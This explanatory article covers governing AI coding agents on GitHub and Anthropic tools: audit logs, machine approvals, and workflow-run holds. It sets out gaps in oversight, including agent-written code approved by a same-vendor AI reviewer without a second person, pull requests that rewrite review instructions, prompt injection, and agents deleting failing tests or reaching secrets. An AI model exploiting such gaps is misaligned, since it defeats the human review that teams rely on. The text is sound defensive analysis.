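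The co-author line doesn't show that Ana reviewed the code, because it is part of the commit and exists before she can read the finished work. GitHub's guide to governing agents calls the person who triggered the agent "the first-line reviewer and co-author" and says that whoever approves the pull request shares responsibility for the result. That is a sensible expectation, but Ana's name will be on the commit even if she never reviews the code.

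Outside Copilot, these names are even weaker evidence, because the software that makes a commit can list anyone as the author. A signature is harder to fake because the signer uses a private key to create a code that matches only that commit. GitHub marks the commit as Verified if the code is valid. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) says the Verified label gives confidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it.

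That helps if someone tries to pass off other code as Copilot's, but a commit that rounds invoices wrongly can still have a valid signature. The agent can also sign a commit before anyone has read it. Ben should treat the label as information about where the code came from and review the code as he would without the label.

Administrators can require signed commits on a branch. Copilot's agent couldn't meet this requirement until April 2026, so it was blocked from repositories that used it. An organization that relied on the requirement to keep the agent out, perhaps without realizing it, now has to block the agent another way.

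### What GitHub's audit log records about agents

For its own agent, GitHub keeps a record of who started the work outside the commits as well. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes the main fields:

- `action` gives the type of event, such as the creation of a pull request.
- `actor_is_agent` is true if an AI agent performed the action.
- `agent_session_id` identifies the session that produced the event, if there was one.
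- `user` names the person who initiated it.

If Ana assigns the invoicing bug to Copilot, an enterprise owner can filter the log for Copilot's actions, find the pull request and see Ana's name in the `user` field. The owner can then use the session identifier to find other events from the same session. Only enterprise owners can use the filter, so a small company may not have it. The filter covers the past 180 days, and GitHub's guide to governing agents recommends copying the log to a separate security system to keep it for longer.

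The log records events such as commits and policy changes, but not each step the agent took. According to GitHub's guide, administrators can read those steps in session transcripts on the website but can't export them. This is now partly out of date, because GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced in July that some enterprise customers could receive prompts, responses and tool calls as data. The feature covers Copilot in the cloud, on the command line and in several code editors, but only for enterprises that manage their users' accounts.

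An agent from another company that uses Ana's token leaves a much less detailed record, with Ana's account as the actor and no GitHub agent session. GitHub's *Security log events* lists `actor_is_agent` among the fields of ordinary events too, but the field is presumably false here because GitHub has no obvious way to tell that a program, not Ana, was using her token. GitHub's guide suggests using this field to watch for agents that bypass rulesets, but such an alert would probably miss an agent that used Ana's exemption.

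Some evidence remains in the audit log. GitHub's *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023) announced that the log could include the type of token or key and a hash of it, a scrambled version that identifies the token without revealing it. Organization owners can search for everything done with one token. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* also lists the user agent, the name a program gives for itself when it contacts GitHub.

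If Ana created a separate token for her agent, an owner can use these details to tell its actions from hers, provided somebody knows which token it had. If she and the agent shared a token, the owner may have to ask her what she remembers. The log won't show what she told the agent to do. Cantina's *Who was the agent acting on behalf of* points out that GitHub's audit log leaves out even the prompts people send to Copilot from their own machines. For another company's agent, an investigator would need that company's records or the history on Ana's laptop.

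## Automated reviewers whose approval counts: Copilot code review and PyTorch's GreenLight

On GitHub, a bot's approval can count toward the number a pull request needs. If a repository requires one approval and a bot gives it, a developer can merge their own pull request without another person opening it. Administrators can prevent this with one setting for automated jobs and another for GitHub's AI reviewer.

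### Approvals from automated jobs

The setting that lets GitHub Actions jobs approve pull requests is the older of the two. GitHub introduced it in January 2022 and left it on by default so that existing workflows would keep working. An organization's administrator had to turn it off to block these approvals. OpenSSF, a foundation that publishes security guidance for software projects, advises against allowing them and rates the problem as high severity, because an attacker could use them to merge malicious code unnoticed.

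A job does what its workflow file specifies, so its approval is only as independent as the people who can edit that file. Even if nobody has tampered with the file, the approval may mean very little. Suppose a team has a job approve every library update that passes the tests. Ben could already see that the tests passed, so he learns nothing more from the approval, but the pull request now has the same green mark as one a colleague approved. If the team is happy to merge such updates unread, exempting the update bot from the approval rule records that decision more openly.

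With the setting off, an agent that runs inside Actions needs an app to open its pull requests. OpenSSF says the setting is on by default, as GitHub did in 2022, but defaults can change, so an administrator should check it.

### What a Copilot approval covers

Until September 2026, Copilot code review could only leave comment reviews, which didn't count toward required approvals. GitHub told users that it "always" left this type of review, but has since changed "always" to "by default".

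On 1 September, GitHub announced that administrators could let Copilot give approvals that count. The feature is in public preview, so GitHub may still change it, and it comes with the Copilot Pro, Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans. It stays off until someone turns it on, and administrators control it at three levels:

- An enterprise can keep approvals off everywhere or let each organization decide.
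- An organization can turn them on or off for all its repositories, turn them on for chosen ones, or let repository administrators decide.
- A repository's administrators can turn them on or off and choose the file paths that Copilot may approve.

If the enterprise and the organization both leave the choice open, a single repository administrator can decide. In a small team, that administrator may well be Ana, who would then be deciding whether her own changes need a colleague's approval.

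The path limit lets a team start with files where a mistake does little harm. Ana's team could let Copilot approve changes to the documentation and have people approve changes to the invoicing code. GitHub's announcement doesn't cover pull requests that change both. A GitHub approval applies to the whole pull request, so Copilot ought to withhold it in that case, but a team can test this in a test repository before relying on it.

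Some files are also poor candidates because Copilot skips them. Qodo's *GitHub Copilot code review*, a guide from a company that sells a rival reviewer, says these include SVG images, logs and the files that list a program's outside libraries. If a pull request upgrades a library and adjusts the code that uses it, Copilot may have read only the code.

Every Copilot review now includes an approval assessment, a statement in its overview comment of whether the pull request looks ready to approve. The assessment doesn't count toward required approvals, but it could still influence Ben. If he sees that Copilot considers the fix ready and approves it ten seconds later, GitHub records a person's approval, although the judgement was mostly Copilot's. Administrators can't prevent this by leaving Copilot's approvals off, because the assessment appears anyway.

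When someone pushes new commits after Copilot has approved, GitHub dismisses the approval "just like a human reviewer's". But a person's approval survives new commits unless the team has turned on dismissal of stale approvals, so it is unclear whether GitHub always dismisses Copilot's approval or does so only when that option is on. If a team turns the option on, new commits will dismiss Copilot's approval in either case.

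Someone must then ask Copilot for a new review, unless the team has set up automatic reviews that include new pushes. GitHub says a review usually takes less than 30 seconds. With both features on, Ana's agent could push a correction and get a new approval within a minute, without anyone looking at the page.

GitHub describes an option for Copilot to approve pull requests but doesn't mention one for it to request changes. Copilot also can't see replies to its comments. If Ben replies that refunds follow a different rounding rule, his colleagues can read the explanation but Copilot can't, even though its approval may count.

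### Code owners, and pull requests from Copilot's own agent

GitHub doesn't say in the announcement or the usage guide whether Copilot can satisfy a code owner requirement. The announcement mentions only the required-approvals rule, which GitHub applies separately.

Reports about other apps conflict on whether a bot's approval can satisfy code owner review. In the community discussion *Is it possible to add GitHub Apps Bot to CODEOWNERS?*, users asked GitHub to allow this, and one called the restriction a "huge limitation". Osterman (2026), announcing automatic approvals from an app called Atmos Pro, tells customers to list the app's bot in CODEOWNERS so that its approval will count. GitHub may have changed its behaviour since the older complaints, or Osterman may have confused the code owner requirement with the ordinary approval count. A team that relies on code owner review to keep a person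 involved should test this with Copilot, and shouldn't list any bot as an owner in the meantime.

The other question is whether Copilot code review can approve pull requests from Copilot cloud agent, which it already reviews. In August 2026 GitHub announced that automatic reviews of these pull requests would be full reviews instead of limited ones. It also removed a limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines, so Copilot can now review, and perhaps approve, changes so large that few people would read them in full.

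GitHub's ban on self-approval might not prevent this, because Copilot's reviewer has its own account, `copilot-pull-request-reviewer[bot]`. If the coding agent opens pull requests through a different app, GitHub would treat the author and reviewer as separate accounts. The requester rule might not prevent it either, because the "another reviewer" it requires could be Copilot.

Ana might therefore assign the invoicing bug to Copilot, get an approval from Copilot and merge the fix herself. She would be the only person involved, and GitHub wouldn't have counted her own approval. Until GitHub rules this out, a team that wants a second person involved can leave Copilot's approvals off or use the people-only ruleset that Charlie Labs recommends.

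### A pull request can change its own review instructions

Teams can guide Copilot's reviews by describing their coding standards in `.github/copilot-instructions.md` or using `AGENTS.md` to point out code that needs closer scrutiny. Copilot used to read these files from the base branch, so editing them in a pull request didn't affect that pull request's review. In July 2026 GitHub switched to the head branch. The switch also covers path-specific instructions and agent skills, which are reusable instructions for particular tasks. At the same time, Copilot began reading `REVIEW.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `GEMINI.md`.

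GitHub made the change for convenience. Previously, a team had to merge new instructions before it could test them. Now Ben can rewrite a confusing instruction, open a pull request and immediately see how Copilot's comments change.

The drawback is that a pull request can change the guidance used to review it, even by accident. Suppose `AGENTS.md` contains a note saying that only an invoice's total should be rounded. An agent fixing a rounding bug also tidies that file and deletes the note as redundant, and its new code rounds incorrectly. Copilot then reviews the code without the note that would have shown the error.

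In July, the team could only lose a useful comment this way, because Copilot couldn't yet give an approval that counted. Since September, its approval can count, so this could lead to a merge. The remedy is to require a person's approval for changes to the instruction files and to exclude those files from the paths Copilot may approve. Qodo advises reviewers to notice when a change modifies the rules used to review it. This is sound advice, but it works only if there is a human reviewer.

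### Claude Ship, and how Anthropic reviews its own code

Anthropic's first managed reviewer, Code Review, uses several agents to look for bugs in a pull request. The launch post, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, described approval as "still a human call". That remains true of Code Review, and Anthropic tells users that the tool's findings neither approve nor block a pull request.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, which adds two agents in public beta. PR Steward repairs failing checks, resolves merge conflicts and pushes commits in response to review comments, while Claude Approvals can approve the change (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claude Ship*). Anthropic's approving reviewer arrived about three months after GitHub's.

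A team using Claude Approvals writes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each path and where Claude may approve. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the system reads the policy from the default branch, normally main, and applies the strictest of the rules that match the pull request. For example, if the policy lets Claude approve documentation but requires a person for invoicing, a pull request that changes both needs a person's approval. The system then counts the approvals and reports who still has to approve. Claude also submits an approving review where the policy allows it.

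Because the policy comes from the default branch, a pull request that loosens it still has to meet the old version. The team can't try out a new policy on the pull request that introduces it, but that limitation seems acceptable for a file that decides who must approve.

A team can also run the policy in a trial mode called observe, in which Claude doesn't approve anything. ryanvale (2026), in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用* (roughly, "Observe mode in Claude Approvals doesn't mean zero side effects"), warns that even a trial can change how much review happens. If the policy covers every file in a pull request, the automatic Code Review usually stops unless a rule requires it. The trial check normally ends as "neutral", which GitHub treats as a pass, so a passing check doesn't show that anything read the code. The policy also can't use test results, so the team has to make its tests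 required checks separately.

In *Claude Approvals*, Mawer (2026) likes the idea but objects to the permissive starter policy because it leaves the files that control how a team's agents behave unprotected. Reading the policy from the default branch doesn't solve this, because if Claude is allowed to approve an edit to `CLAUDE.md`, the new instructions will affect its later work as soon as the edit merges.

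Anthropic is more careful about those files in Claude Ship, whose `/ship` command opens a pull request, reviews it, fixes the findings Claude judges valid and watches the pull request for up to seven days. Osmani (2026) notes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that the command doesn't commit changes to files that set rules, such as `CLAUDE.md` or anything in the `.github/` folder, so the developer has to commit those by hand.

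The command opens the pull request as the developer who ran it. Ana would therefore be the author and couldn't approve it, but Claude could if the policy allowed. Claude would then have written, reviewed, corrected and approved the same change. If Claude Approvals submits reviews through the Claude GitHub App, GitHub would reject its approval of pull requests Claude opened through that app, but not of those it opened as Ana.

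Anthropic already merges some of its own code without a second person. The company keeps most of its code in a monorepo, a single repository for many projects, where the number of changes landing each day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Claude Code, its coding agent, has separate repositories, and Claude writes about 90% of that code. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describe a process in which people read only part of it:

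1. Before the pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the diff without having seen the first agent's work.
2. On the pull request, several agents look for bugs, others vote on whether each finding is real, and a separate pass looks for security problems. Open findings block the merge.
3. A classifier, a program that sorts changes by risk, decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Some paths always need a person.
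4. A merge queue repeats the tests on the latest version of main.
5. Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and the team can quickly switch off or undo a change that causes trouble.

The aim is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author. The team has openly given up the idea that a second person should see every change. It tracks reverts and the incidents that changes cause, and treats a rise in either as a sign that it has saved no human time.

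Mawer advises letting classifiers add reviewers but never remove them, while the Claude Code team's classifier can do both. A classifier that can remove reviewers may mistakenly let a dangerous change through unread. If it can only add them, its mistakes leave the ordinary review requirement in place, but it won't save reviewers any time, which was the Claude Code team's reason for having a classifier.

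Machine review can also run unattended for hours. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than fifty review rounds overnight. An approval from the first round would have covered code that later rounds then changed many times.

### Meta's RADAR and PyTorch's plan for its own version

Meta has published the most detailed account of machine approval, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). It describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which runs on the company's own review platform. A proposed change, which Meta's engineers call a diff, must normally pass all three of RADAR's main stages.

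First, RADAR checks whether the diff is eligible. It excludes open-source code, code subject to financial reporting controls and anything that needs an additional review. A second model then predicts how likely the diff is to cause harm, mainly a production incident, and RADAR compares that score with a threshold. At a threshold of P20, for example, only the safest 20% of diffs qualify. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the code. It accepts a diff only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every change falls into a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests. A single risk signal, such as a suspected bug, sends the diff to a person.

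The default threshold for code written by people is P5. For agents it is P20, and agent tasks with a good record get P50. Agents get looser thresholds because they carry out narrow, repetitive jobs from prepared instructions called runbooks. RADAR merges a runbook's diffs only after the runbook has gone 60 days without a production incident and has a low revert rate. Meta also limits how many of these diffs can merge in a day. Approved diffs from bots wait before merging so that a person can still reject them.

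Ana's one-off request has no such record. Her agent's fix would also change how the company calculates invoices, and RADAR's reviewer has to confirm that a bot's diff contains no business logic needing human judgement. A system like Meta's would probably send the fix to Ben.

Organizations within Meta can loosen these limits. One set such a loose risk threshold for bots that it effectively skips the risk score and relies on the AI reviewer. Mechanical rewrites that involve no AI can also skip the AI reviewer, because engineers have already approved the rule that generates them.

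An engineer whose own diff passes can merge it immediately, and a colleague reviews the code afterwards. If the diff also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it.

In May 2026, PyTorch (2026), an open-source machine learning project in which Meta's engineers play a large part, published a playbook with plans for its own version of RADAR. The system would approve pull requests based on their risk, but only for maintainers who already have the right to approve changes to the files involved. PyTorch said it intended only to remove friction from pull requests that are already easy to review, not to relax its standard for merging.

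This limit depends on the author, whereas GitHub's limit for Copilot depends on the path. PyTorch's approach makes sense if the author has read the code. Under the playbook, when AI code replaces code a person would have written, that person should read and take responsibility for every line. If the maintainer does so, the change has one informed reader. But if an agent opens the pull request through the maintainer's account, neither RADAR nor GitHub can detect whether the maintainer read anything.

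PyTorch doesn't specify in the playbook which account would give the approval, which of GitHub's rules it would satisfy or which checks would come first. The name GreenLight doesn't appear there either, so it's unclear whether that PyTorch tool follows the playbook's rules. The account matters because a bot with write permission could supply an ordinary required approval, but a code owner rule might still require a person's approval.

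### The case for machine approval, and what the figures measure

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, makes the boldest case for approvals like these, drawing on earlier research without a new experiment. Monperrus contends that agents can meet every goal of code review, from finding defects to spreading knowledge of the code, faster and more cheaply than people. Developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. Studies of review before AI found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and seldom catch deep errors in logic.

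Monperrus also argues against the common compromise in which an agent writes the code and a person must approve it. Agents can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing mistakes that are hard to spot in a diff. Reviewers see that the tests pass and approve the change because they lack time to look further. As agents write more, the queue grows and reviewers become more hurried. Monperrus would have an independent agent review the code and reserve human review for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code.

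Vercel, a web hosting company, reached a similar view after finding that a large share of its pull requests merged without comments. It holds that people need to agree on what to build, but AI can often check that the result works. In its largest monorepo, 58% of pull requests now merge without human review.

This is a strong criticism of approval as a formality, but it doesn't show that an AI's approval is more reliable. Some of Monperrus's evidence is about fixing bugs, which is a different skill from reviewing code. Agents can fix more than 80% of the bugs in a well-known benchmark, but there the tests determine whether a fix is right. A reviewer has to notice when the tests, or the request itself, are wrong. If Ana asked for the wrong kind of rounding, an AI reviewer that only checks the code against her request won't catch the mistake.

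Published accuracy figures mostly don't measure how often automated reviewers miss bugs, which is how an approver does harm. GitHub gave no accuracy figures when it announced Copilot's approvals. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of Code Review's findings as incorrect, and that the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted it. Those are good results for a reviewer that comments, but the 1% figure doesn't cover missed bugs. Code Review found nothing in 69% of pull requests of fewer than 50 lines, and nobody has published how many of those contained a bug.

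Several companies have instead reported what happened after their changes merged. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* gives results from Customer.io, and Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* relays figures from Intercom.

| Company or team | Extent of machine approval | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | RADAR reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 | A third of the revert rate of other diffs, and one-fiftieth of the incident rate |
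| Customer.io | 500 pull requests | No production incidents; time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes |
| Intercom | More than 19% of pull requests | Reverts of 0.53% for AI-written backend code, against 5.39% for code written by people |
| Claude Code team | Not stated | Merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share reverted fell by more than 40% |

Meta's comparison favours RADAR because the system selects the safest diffs and leaves the rest to people, and those diffs would probably have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. The rates also cover every diff RADAR reviewed, including those it declined to approve, so they aren't an error rate for its approvals. Adams and colleagues add that experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. That is more direct evidence of whether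 human review would have helped, although people judging an incident in hindsight can't be sure what a reviewer would have noticed.

The evidence on speed is clearer, though the reported figure needs correcting. Adams and colleagues write that RADAR cut the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. DX, which publishes a newsletter on software development, takes the figure to mean that diffs closed 3.3 times faster, a cut of about 70%.

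Customer.io's record is encouraging but short. Even if one approved change in 200 caused an incident, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing none in 500 changes. Intercom compares revert rates by who wrote the code, not by who approved it. The Claude Code team changed many things at once, including how it tests and releases code, so its falling revert rate can't be credited to machine approval alone.

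Together, these results support machine approval only for routine changes where mistakes are easy to undo. Greptile, whose AI reviewer can approve pull requests on several platforms, also recommends the feature only for low-risk changes. According to DX, developers want a tool that raises issues and still requires human review.

Monperrus answers some objections better than others. One is that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. Monperrus proposes specialized reviewers for security problems and, for missed defects in general, several independent agents that must agree. Agents built on different models might well help. Copilot reviewing Copilot, or Claude reviewing Claude, is a weaker safeguard, even when the reviewer starts without the coding agent's notes.

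Another risk is prompt injection, in which text hidden in a pull request manipulates the AI that reads it. Monperrus concedes that no defence fully solves this problem and that human reviewers don't face it. The risk is a good reason not to let machines approve contributions from strangers, and PyTorch's plan to limit machine approvals to trusted maintainers would prevent that.

Accountability is harder to delegate. If the wrong rounding reaches customers, someone has to explain why the company accepted the change, and Copilot can't do that. Monperrus argues that ethical scrutiny should happen while software is being planned and while it is monitored after release, with people still deciding the risky cases. That could work if a team names a person who answers for each machine-approved change. Under the Claude Code team's rule, "You land it, you own it", Ana is responsible for the fix she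 merges even if nobody else has read it.

Meta may already be able to measure how often machine approval goes wrong. When RADAR lets an engineer merge first and get a review later, a colleague still reads code that the system has passed. The share of those later reviews that find a serious problem would approximate the error rate, but Adams and colleagues did not include it in their evaluation. A smaller team could estimate its own rate by having Ben read a random sample of the pull requests that Copilot approved.

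## Holding GitHub Actions workflows until a person approves the run

Teams usually test a pull request before anyone approves it, so that reviewers know the change works before they spend time reading it. But tests execute the changed code, which in an agent's pull request may be code nobody has read. By default, GitHub therefore requires a separate approval before GitHub Actions workflows run on Copilot's pull requests. This approval doesn't count toward a merge, and approving the merge doesn't start the tests.

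### Why a test run can do damage

GitHub Actions runs workflows, which are files in `.github/workflows/` that list commands to run after an event such as a push. A typical test workflow downloads the proposed code, installs the libraries it needs, builds it and runs its tests. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* warns that build and test commands, configuration files and the libraries a change brings in can all run code chosen by the change's author.

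The damage a run can do depends on what it can access. Every run gets a built-in token for the repository, sometimes with write permission. The run may also get secrets, which are passwords and keys stored for workflows. For example, if Copilot writes a test that begins by deleting old invoices, and the run has the password to the real invoice database, the test could delete customers' records even though nobody intended harm.

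A pull request can also change the workflow file itself. On an ordinary pull request, GitHub uses the version that would result from the merge, so an edit takes effect before anyone approves it. GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the `.github/workflows` folder before they approve a run.

Open-source projects faced this problem with strangers long before they faced it with agents. A stranger usually works in a fork, a separate copy of the repository. GitHub gives workflow runs from forks a read-only token and withholds the other secrets. In 2021 GitHub also began requiring someone with write access to approve runs for first-time contributors. Since those runs can't reach secrets, GitHub describes abusive ones mainly as "an annoyance for maintainers".

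The approval matters more for Copilot's pull requests than for those from forks, because Copilot pushes to a branch in the repository itself. GitHub mentions access to secrets in its warning about removing the hold, so a team shouldn't assume that the restrictions on forks also apply to Copilot's pull requests.

### From the 2025 preview to the opt-out

In April 2025 GitHub announced, as a public preview, that Copilot's actions would no longer start workflows automatically. It reused the approval process for forks:

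1. Copilot opens a pull request or pushes a commit.
2. GitHub creates the workflow runs but marks them `action_required` before any job starts.
3. The waiting runs appear in the merge box at the bottom of the pull request.
4. Someone inspects the changes and presses "Approve and run workflows".

GitHub deletes a run that nobody has approved after 30 days.

GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* compares Copilot to an outside contributor to an open-source project. The comparison is approximate because the 2021 rule applied to first-time contributors, while GitHub does not describe Copilot becoming exempt from the hold after merging enough good work.

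GitHub announced in March 2026 that repository administrators can remove the approval requirement by turning off "Require approval for workflow runs", which is on by default. GitHub warns that Copilot's code could then change the repository or access its Actions secrets before anyone has reviewed the code. The setting applies to the whole repository, and GitHub doesn't describe a way to exempt only harmless workflows.

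### Who may press the button, and how often

The 2025 announcement said in one place that administrators would have to approve a run, and in another that any user with write access could. Later documentation, including GitHub's *Application card*, which describes the safeguards on its agents, says that users with write access can approve runs.

None of these pages mentions a rule against the requester approving the workflow run. Copilot takes instructions only from people with write access, so Ana already has the permission she needs to approve it. She can ask for the invoicing fix and start its tests herself, although her approval won't count toward merging it. The hold gives one person a chance to look at the code before it runs, but that person can be Ana, so Ben doesn't have to be involved.

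A program could also give the approval. In 2025 GitHub said that an account or app with write permission for Actions could approve runs through GitHub's API. A team that wants a person to decide should leave that permission off its agents' tokens. Similarly, Anthropic's own app can't approve waiting runs.

GitHub holds workflows both when Copilot opens a pull request and when it pushes changes. Each approval applies to a single run rather than to the pull request, so a new push needs a new approval. Developers report approving the tests, asking Copilot for a correction and then having to approve the tests again.

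GitHub describes the hold only for Copilot's own pushes, so if Ana pushes a correction to Copilot's branch, the workflows may start immediately. Those runs would execute Copilot's earlier commits as well as her correction, so she should read those commits before adding to them.

### What Copilot tests before the hold applies

Copilot doesn't need anyone's permission to run tests while it works. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a temporary environment in which the agent can change the code and test it. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools*, Copilot automatically runs:

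- the project's own tests and its linter, a program that flags likely mistakes and poor style
- CodeQL, which looks for security flaws in the code
- a comparison of newly added libraries with GitHub's database of known vulnerabilities
- secret scanning, for passwords and keys left in the code
- Copilot code review, for a second opinion.

Copilot tries to fix any problems before it asks Ana for a review. The security and review tools are free and on by default, but a repository administrator can turn individual ones off, for example if CodeQL takes too long. In June 2026 GitHub said that automatic validation had prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since October 2025, but it didn't say how many had got through.

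The hold is still useful even though these tests also execute unreviewed code, because code in the agent's environment can reach less than code in a workflow. The agent's environment has a firewall by default and receives none of the repository's or organization's Actions secrets, only those that someone has added to a special `copilot` environment. That separation depends on the team's choices. GitHub's *Organization runner controls for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) notes that a team can run the agent on its own machines to give it access to internal resources. Organization administrators can set a default machine for every repository and lock the choice, which is worth doing if only some machines are suitably isolated.

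The tests Copilot runs are useful, but they don't replace required checks. Tests that need a password may not work in the agent's environment, and a session stops after 59 minutes even if the task is unfinished. Ana may also add a commit after the agent has finished, or main may change. A required check gives a result for the pull request that GitHub can enforce at the merge. Both use the pull request's version of the tests, so if Copilot has deleted the test that would have failed, neither helps much and Ben still has to notice the deletion in the diff.

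Required checks also help when someone forgets to approve the workflow run. GitHub doesn't list `action_required` among the results that satisfy a required check, so the fix should stay blocked until someone starts the tests and they pass. Without required checks, Ben could approve a fix whose tests never started, and Ana could merge it.

A required check can also stay pending when a workflow's filters exclude the branch or the changed files. GitHub blocks the merge, but the workflow never started, so there is no run to approve. The team has to correct the filter or the requirement instead.

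### Two workflows in Ana's repository

Suppose two workflows start whenever someone updates a pull request in Ana's repository. The first runs unit tests, which check small pieces of the invoicing code. It uses no secrets, and its token can only read the repository. The second builds the proposed version and puts it on a temporary website, where the finance team can try it. This preview workflow uses a key to the company's cloud account, stored as a repository secret.

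With the hold in place, both workflows wait. Ana wants the test results, but the button appears to release every waiting run on the pull request, so clicking it would also start the preview. She therefore has to inspect the change as carefully as she would before giving the code access to the cloud key, even if she only wants to know whether the rounding is right.

If the administrator removes the hold, the tests start after every push and Copilot's mistakes show up sooner. But the preview also starts, so code that nobody has read runs with access to the key.

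The team could first narrow the permissions by replacing the key with one that can only update the preview website. The cloud provider would enforce that limit whatever the workflow does. Limits written in the workflow file are weaker because the pull request can change them. For instance, Copilot might combine the two workflows into one when asked to speed up the tests, which would give the test code access to the preview key. A changed workflow could also still read any other secret stored for the whole repository.

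A better arrangement is to put the key in an environment, which in GitHub Actions is a named deployment target with its own secrets and conditions. The environment can require a chosen person to approve a job before the job can use the key. The unit tests then start automatically, while the preview waits for approval. The approval requirement is part of the repository's settings, so Copilot can't remove it by editing a workflow file.

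| Arrangement | Unit tests | Preview | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hold | Wait after every Copilot push | Waits for the same approval | Someone may release both just to get test results |
| Remove the hold | Start immediately | Starts immediately with the cloud key | Unread code can use the key |
| Remove it after narrowing permissions | Start immediately | Starts immediately with a limited key | An edited workflow may reach other repository secrets |
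| Remove it after moving the key to an environment that needs approval | Start immediately | Waits for the chosen person | That person may approve without reading the code |

The last arrangement suits Ana's team best, provided it has first moved or deleted every other valuable secret. A team that doesn't know which secrets its repository contains should keep the hold until it finds out. It should also check where the tests run, because tests without secrets may still reach internal systems if they run on the company's own machines. GitHub therefore recommends isolating such machines and not reusing them between runs, at least for workflows with elevated trust.

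Environments can also limit which branches may use them. For a run on an ordinary pull request, GitHub used to check the name of the head branch. Since late 2025, it has checked a reference to the trial merge instead, in the form `refs/pull/number/merge`, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). The preview environment has to accept those references, so a rule based on Copilot's branch names won't work there. An environment for the live invoicing system can accept only main, which keeps its secrets away from these runs no matter who opened the pull request.

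The `pull_request_target` trigger is a poor substitute for teams that find the hold slow, because GitHub gives its runs the repository's secrets and, for environment rules, treats them as coming from the default branch. These runs are safe only if they use trusted code from that branch and don't build the pull request's code. GitHub scheduled a default block on this trigger for 2 December 2026 in public repositories that hadn't set their own policy.

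### Slower feedback and approval by habit

GitHub acknowledges that the hold "slows down the feedback loop" for checking Copilot's work. If Ana assigns the agent a task before lunch and forgets to approve the workflow run, she may return to a finished pull request with no results from the repository's tests. If she then asks for a correction, the new run also waits for her approval. Some developers complain that the agent makes several corrections in a row without getting test results for any of them.

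The number of approvals grows with the number of pushes. If a developer gives Copilot five tasks and each takes three pushes, someone has to approve workflow runs 15 times. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* says one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch, while people's capacity to review hasn't grown to match. GitHub recommends leaving comments on Copilot's pull requests in a batch instead of one at a time, which should reduce the number of runs to approve.

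The more serious problem is that people may stop inspecting the code before they approve a run. Ana is supposed to inspect the fix before the tests run, but the test results would help her decide whether it deserves a careful reading. It would be natural to approve the run first and read the fix afterwards. There are no good figures on how often people do this, but a team that knows it approves runs without looking gets delays and very little protection. It would do better to require approval only where credentials are involved, as in the preview environment.

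### Which other agents' runs wait

The hold depends on how an agent opened its pull request, even when the code and the workflows are the same.

| How the agent opens the pull request | Do its workflow runs wait for approval? |
|---|---|
| As Copilot cloud agent | Yes, unless an administrator has removed the hold |
| With the built-in token of an Actions job | Yes |
| As Claude or Codex, assigned through GitHub | Unclear |
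| With an app's token | Not by default |
| With a personal access token, including Ana's | Not by default |
| From a fork of a public repository | Depends on the contributor and the repository's settings |

Until June 2026, pull requests that a workflow job opened with the built-in token couldn't run the repository's tests, and GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) says people could accidentally merge them untested. Now the runs wait for a person's approval, as Copilot's do, each time the job opens, updates or reopens the pull request.

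GitHub says in general terms that Claude and Codex get the same protections as Copilot, but it doesn't mention the workflow hold, so a team should check in a test repository whether the approval button appears. The repository's Copilot settings also control the automatic scans of code written by Claude and Codex, so turning off CodeQL for Copilot presumably turns it off for them too.

The largest gap in the workflow hold is agents that use an app's or a person's token. GitHub suggests those tokens to developers who want tests to start without an approval, so an agent's vendor may have chosen one for convenience. The preview environment protects the cloud key in this case too, because its condition doesn't depend on who opened the pull request.

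An administrator can also restrict which accounts start workflows. In June 2026 GitHub (2026) introduced workflow execution protections in public preview, with rules that can cover users, repository roles, apps and Copilot. By default, anyone with write access can trigger a workflow, but the new rules let an organization give an agent write access without letting it trigger workflows. They block a run instead of holding it for approval, so an agent's pull request could get stuck if its tests are required. The rules can also limit who uses a particular trigger. Ana's team could make the preview workflow manual and let only maintainers start it. A trial mode shows what a rule would have blocked before it is enforced.

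### Suspicious runs in public repositories

Since July 2026, GitHub has also held workflow runs in public repositories when it identifies the runs as potentially malicious. This hold can apply to runs from any account, and no one has to turn it on. GitHub introduced it after attackers used stolen credentials to push workflows that collected more credentials (GitHub, 2026).

A collaborator with write access must review and approve the held run while signed in to GitHub's website, so a thief who has only Ana's token can push a workflow but can't approve the run. This is stricter than the process GitHub described for Copilot in 2025, which also allowed approval through the API. GitHub doesn't say that the collaborator must be someone other than the person whose account started the run, so the hold doesn't guarantee that a second person reviews it.

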